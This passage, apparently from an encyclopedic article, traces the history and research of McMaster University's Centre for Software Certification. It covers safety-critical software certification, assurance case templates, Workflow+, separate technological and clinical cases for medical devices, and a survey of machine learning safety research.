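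3. Developers document requirements badly, along with their assumptions about the system's surroundings.
4. Nobody fully understands when to use inspection, testing or mathematical analysis.
5. No theory adds up what different verification techniques have covered.
6. Measures of test coverage leave out timing, tolerances and the interaction of programs running at once.
7. Companies cannot predict what verification and certification will cost.
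8. Tools do not work together, so a small change can take a large effort.
9. Laws, lawyers and politics get in the way.

Anyone who had worked at Darlington in 1989 would have recognized the first hurdle. Regulators still faced it in November 2010, when the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission asked in a set of slides whether to use independent assessors, as one European approach did, or to require certification of safety equipment and its software, as Finland did.

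Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford thought the fifth hurdle was the most important, and explained that it would have come first if the participants hadn't wanted to tackle easier ones first. Suppose a theorem prover has verified 70% of a program's modules and tests have exercised 90% of its branches. These figures measure different things, so nobody can add them up or say how much of the program's behaviour remains unexamined. With a common measure, success with one technique would reduce the work left for the others, and the gaps would be visible.

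Only 15 people took part in the December meeting, so the list is a small group's opinion. Hatcliff and his co-authors point out that it largely agrees with a 2007 report on dependable software from the US National Academies, which the group had not used to compile it. The list also shows how early this work was, since the consortium was promoting product-focused standards when, by its own account, nobody had clearly defined the evidence those standards would require.

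### The pacemaker challenge

The consortium needed something to practise on, so Larson persuaded Boston Scientific to release a plain-English specification of a ten-year-old pacemaker. The McMaster laboratory issued it as a challenge to software engineers everywhere. Students at the University of Minnesota designed the hardware, and Lawford arranged for 50 circuit boards to be made.

Entrants would build the software and submit evidence that it was safe. The SCC planned to assess the entries with its own product-focused certification process, testing both the software and the process. The FDA said it would take part. A student contest at a major software engineering conference also used the specification in 2009. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2014, when Wassyng and two colleagues published the report of a seminar devoted to it.

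### A centre at McMaster

Funding for a permanent centre came in 2009, when McMaster University's *Researchers leading projects worth more than $31M* announced C$6,924,691 from the Ontario Research Fund, a provincial programme, for a "Centre for Safety-Critical Software Certification". The federal government and industry were to match the grant, bringing the total to almost $21 million. This was three times the provincial grant, so each of the three funders was probably meant to pay a third. The university called the centre the first of its kind in North America and the second in the world.

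The plan involved 19 researchers from three universities and eight industrial partners, including Ontario Power Generation and the nuclear software company Systemware. It covered pacemakers, health monitors, banking, financial reporting and nuclear reactors. Maibaum was the principal investigator, although the photo caption in the announcement lists all three founders as co-principal investigators. The university's grant record lists only Maibaum and dates the award from January 2009 to January 2014.

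The centre became the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert), with Wassyng as its first director. Its stated mandate is to develop methods and tools for safe, secure and dependable software, get them into industrial use, and train graduate students to lead the development of safety-critical systems.

### Reactors, cars and medical devices

The nuclear work continued directly from Darlington. A power plant was replacing its shutdown systems with programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that engineers program by connecting ready-made "function blocks". Linna Pang, a doctoral student, developed ways to prove automatically that the plant's function block designs met their requirements. McSCert reports that the tools satisfied the regulator's requirements and that Systemware used them to verify the new systems in much less time than manual methods had taken. In her papers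 with Wassyng and Lawford, Pang used tabular expressions and the theorem prover PVS, as the Darlington redesign had.

The centre joined a C$16 million automotive software project with General Motors Canada, IBM Canada and Malina Software. Research Money's *Automotive partnership fund makes four awards* puts the public contribution at $10.6 million. Wassyng was on the research team. In separate work for a large carmaker, a graduate student used tabular expressions, a notation earlier used for reactor trips, to simplify the logic by which software switches between modes of operation. The carmaker adopted the method in its production code.

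Wassyng also led an IBM-funded project on dependable software for medical devices, announced in 2012. Later the centre worked with Arrayus, a company developing an ultrasound machine for surgery without incisions. The team analysed the machine's hazards and split the safety argument into one part on whether the machine produces the right output and another on whether that output is safe and effective for a particular treatment. The company can reuse the first part for each new treatment.

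These accounts come mostly from the centre, which presents them as success stories on a page advertising its services. They are good evidence that companies adopted some of its methods, but they include no figures for faults avoided or money saved.

### Advising regulators

Wassyng consulted for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2009 and 2013–2014, and was one of ten researchers it chose for an "Expert Clinic" in 2010. He has also worked with the FDA on the safety of digital systems. McSCert says it has advised both agencies, as well as the Canadian nuclear regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre recommended that regulators use templates for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. Developers would work from a template while building the system, and the regulator would judge the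 completed argument. This addresses the first of the SCC's hurdles, because a developer with a template knows what to produce.

### Who has run the centre

A McMaster University biography that names Wassyng as director must date from about 2012, because it describes a project from that year as recent. Lawford, previously associate director, had succeeded him by about 2017, judging by the staff and conferences listed on the page where Lawford calls himself current director. As director, Lawford led a $2 million project on vehicle safety with General Motors Canada, which McMaster University announced in *McMaster Engineering researchers awarded funding to advance software safety for next-generation vehicles*.

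Richard Paige took over in 2020, according to his faculty page, *Dr. Richard Paige*. He had come to McMaster in January 2019 from the University of York in England, where he had worked since 2001. He specialises in model-driven engineering, in which developers build software from formal models. He and Wassyng published their first joint paper in Paige's first year at McMaster.

Lawford has since returned to the post. McSCert now lists him as acting director, although its entry for Paige still lists Paige as the current director. An earlier version of the page lists Paige as director and Lawford as a former director, so Paige held the post before Lawford returned to it. By August 2026, McMaster University's *Dr. Mark Lawford* gave his title as director rather than acting director.

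Wassyng remains at the university. In February 2026, McMaster University's *Dr. Alan Wassyng* listed him as a professor and graduate advisor for software engineering. In March, the university's directory of experts also listed him as a member of the McMaster Institute for Energy Studies.

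## Research on assurance cases and machine learning

The assurance case templates that McSCert recommends to regulators come from a line of research that Wassyng and his colleagues began as sceptics. British industry had used safety cases, an older form limited to safety, for decades before North American regulators took much interest. In 2010 the FDA began recommending them for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs such as insulin. The pumps had been failing at an "alarming rate", according to Wassyng, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*

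### An assurance case for an insulin pump

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its insulin pump does what it was designed to do, with a tolerable risk of harm, in its intended environment. Four sub-claims, paraphrased from the 2015 paper, support that top claim. Each has its own evidence, most of it invented for this example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements are correct and include the necessary safety limits | A hazard analysis, and a review of the maximum dose by diabetes specialists |
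| The pump meets its requirements, and building it added no uncontrolled hazards | Test results, and an automated check of the code that left no problem unresolved |
| Foreseeable changes will not make the pump less safe | A design record showing that each likely change affects one module |
| The pump stays safe when hardware fails | Tests with a flat battery, a jammed motor and a blocked tube |

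A regulator worried about blocked tubes can go straight to the relevant test. But the table doesn't show why the four sub-claims together establish the top claim. The manufacturer might reason that a pump can hurt someone because its requirements are wrong, it doesn't meet them, somebody changed it, or a part broke.

Once the reasoning is written down, a critic can object that a pump with no faults might also harm a patient if it is used in conditions it wasn't designed for. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later book chapter by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, replaced the sub-claim about hardware failure with one that people will operate the system within its stated assumptions.

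### The case against safety cases

Wassyng, Maibaum, Lawford and Hans Bherer first took up assurance cases in a 2010 workshop paper, *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* The same four set out their objections in slides that year. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues, 2010) compares safety cases with the codes that civil engineers follow. For instance, the Canadian concrete standard requires the concrete in a thin shell to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. Inspectors can test that requirement, and they will all test it the same way.

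In a safety case, by contrast, the developer chooses the argument and the evidence, so officials may receive hundreds of cases with little in common, and reading one teaches them little about how to judge the next. Another problem, according to the slides, is that American medical devices must be effective as well as safe, and safety cases were not designed to handle the tension between the two.

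Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop, two advocates of safety cases quoted in the slides, argue that detailed rules preserve old practice and encourage companies to treat safety as the regulator's responsibility. Maibaum and colleagues reply that engineers update their codes regularly, and that such arguments "favour creativity and progress over safety".

The comparison with concrete has a weakness, largely acknowledged in the slides. The concrete code rests on tested theory and agreed measurements, while software engineers had few accepted measures of quality and based most of their standards on anecdote. Detailed rules without that foundation could force every company to follow the same bad advice. The complaint about regulators' workload is more convincing, because it holds whether or not anyone knows the right rules.

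The group liked safety cases as a way of organising an argument. In their 2011 paper on Darlington, Wassyng and colleagues even wrote that the evidence for the redesigned shutdown software had been a safety case in substance, if not in form. But they warned that there was little or no theory of how to:

- make trade-offs between different combinations of evidence;
- connect claims to evidence in a consistent, predictable way;
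- evaluate the evidence through justifications given in the case;
- find gaps in an argument that nothing has been left out;
- present the cases in one field consistently, so that certifiers can build expertise.

The insulin pump shows why trade-offs are hard. One manufacturer might test its software heavily and run a static analysis, an automated search of the code for errors. Another might test less but use a certified compiler and a programming language that rules out many of those errors. Both have relevant evidence, but without a theory, a regulator can only use personal judgement to decide which has more.

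### Templates as standards

In 2010 the group thought that templates might help regulators "but probably not enough". Five years later they proposed that a template for one type of product could replace existing standards for developing it. The template would be an almost complete assurance case, written before development starts. It would contain the argument, the kinds of evidence required and the criteria for that evidence, and the developer would fill in the details.

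This was partly because the real assurance cases they had seen in industry showed how claims were divided but not why the parts added up to the whole. In his talk *A Template for an Assurance Case*, Wassyng (2015) compared the phrase "Argue over mitigation of hazards" to proving that there are infinitely many primes with "Argue over the product of known primes + 1". The second phrase names the trick in Euclid's proof but omits the reasoning that the new number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any known prime, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list.

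The authors acknowledge that readers cannot check how common the fault was, because the industrial cases were confidential. They recall one submission whose top claim amounted to "we followed an accepted process".

They also objected to the usual practice of building a case around a list of hazards. Nobody can prove such a list complete, and fixing one hazard may create another. A device that controls every listed hazard can still fail to do what its users need, and they may then improvise. The 2015 paper repeats an account of radiation machines whose operators removed a protective cone because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. The group therefore makes its top claim that the device does its job, and addresses hazards lower in the case.

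A template has to allow for differences between products, which Wassyng illustrates with insulin pumps. Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark, so the template needs an optional branch covering the light and its drain on the battery. Pumps connect to the patient's tubing through a standard fitting or some other kind, and the developer would complete only the branch for the fitting used. Some pumps accept glucose readings from a meter, some accept readings typed in by hand, and some accept both. A pump that accepts both needs both branches because the risks differ. For instance, a wireless or wired link to a meter gives an attacker an opening that manual entry does not.

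If every manufacturer used the same template, regulators would get better at finding faults in it, and experts could fix a faulty argument once for everyone. Small companies might find such a standard easier to follow than the existing ones. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for developers to decide later that whatever evidence they have is good enough. These benefits address the group's complaints about inconsistent cases and unpredictable links between claims and evidence. The committee writing the template would still face the trade-off problem, because it would have to decide by consensus how much evidence is enough.

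The 2015 paper offers one example as evidence that templates would help. Buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, had led to patients' deaths although commercial tools could easily detect such errors. The FDA then recommended static analysis of pump software, in effect telling manufacturers what claim, argument and evidence it wanted. The example is a good reason to specify evidence, but an ordinary standard could also require static analysis.

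The trials were at an early stage. A master's student was developing a template for insulin pumps, and the group had preliminary ideas for cars. Wassyng and colleagues write that they "do not have proof yet" that one structure can cover a whole class of products. They expected the top-level claims to be the same for every product, although they had replaced one of the four since 2015. They also worried that developers would fill in the blanks without thinking, that templates would have omissions, and that no template could yet handle a system built from other systems.

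The dblp bibliography lists two later papers, from 2019 and 2020, that Wassyng co-wrote with Thomas Chowdhury on criteria for evaluating assurance cases systematically.

### Workflow+

With templates, people still have to write the argument and keep it up to date. *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019) introduced Workflow+, which derives the argument from a model of the development work. The model has three layers: the tasks and their order, the data that passes between them, and the constraints from which the argument follows.

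For the insulin pump, a much simplified model might contain three tasks. The first lists hazards, the second turns them into safety requirements, and the third turns the requirements into tests. A constraint requires every hazard to lead to a requirement and every requirement to a passed test. If the engineers list "air bubble in the tube" and nobody writes a requirement for it, a tool can find the missing link. If no link is missing, every listed hazard has a requirement with a passed test. When an engineer later changes a requirement, the links show which tests to repeat.

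This addresses two of the problems from 2011, connecting claims to evidence and finding gaps, though it finds only certain gaps. The constraint in the example cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed or an existing requirement that would not stop the bubble, so people still have to make those judgements.

Diskin and colleagues compared their approach with Goal Structuring Notation, the most popular way of drawing assurance cases, and concluded that the older notation "does not fulfil its promises". Their main criticism was that it leaves the data mostly implicit. They were judging a rival to their own approach, but the criticism fits the group's earlier complaint that diagrams showed the structure of a case without its reasoning.

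The trials have been mainly in the car industry. In *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) describe using Workflow+ on safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles and on ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. They report, based on feedback from industrial partners, that Workflow+ could model the companies' ad hoc safety processes and made changes easier to trace. Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2022) explain how to generate an assurance case from a model and discuss an "initial evaluation" in practice.

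*Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024), presented at an SCC meeting in May 2024, addressed a problem much like the one the nuclear regulator had raised in 1990. Carmakers want to send out software changes far more often, to many variants of a car and with nobody supervising the installation. Wassyng and his co-authors said existing assurance methods would not keep up.

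Some of the developers, including Paige and Polack, write in *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* that Workflow+ offers limited support for precise contracts, which state what a task needs from its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Such contracts would permit more powerful automatic checks. Wassyng did not co-write the paper.

Wassyng and three colleagues presented their most general account, *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2026), at a safety conference in 2025. They give principles for organising information about a system before using it in an argument. They identify two obstacles: engineers lack a workable, systematic way to produce arguments that are both sound and understandable, and they tend to include unnecessary details of the system. Extra detail makes an argument harder to read and more likely to need rewriting after a change.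 Wassyng and his colleagues intend the principles for assurance cases in general, not only for Workflow+.

Support for these claims comes from reasoning and from trials that the developers ran with their partners. A harder test would be to plant flaws in several assurance cases, some made with Workflow+ and some without, and see which flaws independent reviewers find.

### One case for the machine, another for the treatment

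The group's medical work shows that structuring an assurance case better can help without new software. Arrayus's MRI-guided ultrasound machine focuses sound waves to heat and destroy tissue, and can treat conditions such as uterine fibroids and pancreatic cancer. A single assurance case for it has to cover the machine, every treatment and the different ways patients' bodies respond.

In *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (2023), Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, including Wassyng, borrowed the nuclear industry's rule of separating safety from control. They applied it to the assurance argument rather than to the device itself.

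They call the argument about the machine's output the technological case and the argument about its effect on patients the clinical case. The clinical case may refer to the technological one, but never the other way round.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the technological case shows the machine can focus to within 1 millimetre. A clinical case for fibroids needs 2 millimetres, so it can use that result and deal mainly with patients. The case for a new treatment that needs 1.5 millimetres can use it too, with no change to the technological case. If a third treatment needs half a millimetre, the company has to improve the machine or produce better evidence. If the technological case had relied on facts about fibroid patients, someone would have had to recheck it for every new treatment.

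The dividing line may be harder to draw in practice because tissue absorbs and bends ultrasound, so where the energy lands depends partly on the patient. The paper includes the top levels of the cases but not the detailed arguments or evidence beneath them. The authors believe the split can "significantly reduce" complexity, but they give no measurements to support this. Two of the six worked for Arrayus.

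The separation also created a new problem, because a company that modifies the machine has to know which clinical cases relied on the part that changed. In *Linking Medical Device Assurance Cases*, De Moraes Machado, Lawford and colleagues, including Wassyng, (2025) identify the lack of traceable links between the two cases as a key gap. They propose a metamodel, which describes the kinds of items and links that the cases may contain. Like Workflow+, this approach makes dependencies explicit.

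### A survey of machine learning research

An assurance case requires someone to be able to say what the system should do. This is difficult with machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) described "an uneasy feeling" about the spread of machine learning into safety-critical systems. They suspected that researchers were putting more effort into using it there than into checking that the results were safe.

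Their survey covered published papers, so nobody answered a questionnaire. The five authors, all at McMaster, searched 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning from 2015 to 2020. They looked for titles containing a word such as "safety" or "risk" and a machine learning term, and added relevant papers that they already knew. This gave them 140 papers, some of which fell into more than one category:

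| Subject | Total | Safety | Software engineering | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 | 14 | 4 | 23 |
| The safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| Using machine learning to analyse safety | 74 | 51 | 14 | 11 |

(The figures for the three fields add up to 41, 41 and 76, slightly more than the stated totals. The authors do not explain the difference.)

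The researchers did not find the gap they expected between the first two rows, a result they called "too good to be true". They reasoned that engineers who put machine learning into a car may never use the word "safety" in their papers' titles. So they added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport and searched them for machine learning terms alone. In six years, one had no papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning, and the other had only a couple.

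They concluded that their hypothesis would have been true before 2020, when the number of papers on the safety of such systems increased. The attention to the topic in many fields encouraged them, but they found the car industry "disconcerting", if their two conferences were representative of it.

Those conclusions go further than the evidence supports. The main search favoured papers about safety, so it probably missed much of the work that simply used machine learning. The transport search had no such filter, so its results cannot be compared with the rest. Some of the 140 papers have little to do with safety-critical systems. One is about car insurance, and two are about "safe screening rules" in statistics, where "safe" means a variable can be discarded without changing the answer. A rise in a single year may not last, and a count of papers cannot show how carefully companies tested their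 products.

Wassyng has also worked on applications of deep learning. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on detecting system failures with deep learning and a 2023 paper on preparing eye images so that deep learning can better classify a disease of premature babies.

The survey covers research only up to 2020. The concern it raises about the spread of machine learning has become more pressing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes significant growth in the use of AI in safety-critical systems since 2017. Research on assuring such systems has expanded too. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, an idea close to the McMaster group's, for systems whose behaviour keeps changing.

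Leading AI developers have also included safety cases in their policies, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before autonomous AI systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. There is therefore less of the neglect that the survey set out to measure, but nobody has shown that the new methods are adequate.

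### AI at the Software Certification Consortium

The Software Certification Consortium has had to deal with the same change. The theme of its May 2025 meeting was the remote operation of safety-critical systems, but six of the nine talks had AI or language models in their titles. Three were about using AI on assurance cases. According to slides from the meeting, language models are attractive for this work because assurance cases can be large, informal and full of errors, and the models can analyse informal arguments cheaply.

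One of the three talks proposed having a model generate "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim, which engineers would then try to rule out. This could help with the long-standing problem of finding gaps in assurance cases. A panel discussed the danger of using AI to assure the safety of AI and asked whether the field was creating "self-licking ice cream".

The Software Certification Consortium met in May 2026 at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Maryland. Six of the eleven talks on the programme mentioned AI, language models or the "agentic era". The proportion had not risen, but more of the talks were about using AI to develop critical software, including aircraft software. Mats Heimdahl of the University of Minnesota, one of the consortium's early members, asked whether automation would cause a "loss of collateral validation". He was presumably referring to the way people notice mistakes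 while doing work by hand. Hohendorf had valued the Darlington tables for a similar reason. Wassyng is not listed as a speaker at either meeting.

Wassyng's own involvement is clearer in the consortium's planned book, *Software Certification: Challenges and Promising Directions*, which he is editing with Barbara Gallina, Sébastien Mosser, Richard Paige and Bill Scherlis. Mosser circulated the editors' plan in July 2025 in *Call for book chapters* (Mosser, 2025). The editors wanted 10 to 15 chapters on certification "in the world of AI", covering both AI as a tool for certifiers and systems that make significant use of AI.

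The editors also wanted about five chapters on broader challenges, such as checking requirements and choosing whether to certify products or processes. These "should not focus primarily on AI", though they could discuss problems that AI creates or makes worse. The editors wanted these chapters to lay a foundation. They expected the state of the art in AI to change rapidly, so they suggested a follow-up volume in a few years. They planned to publish the first volume with Springer in summer 2026, and the consortium scheduled a half-hour update on it for its May meeting that year.
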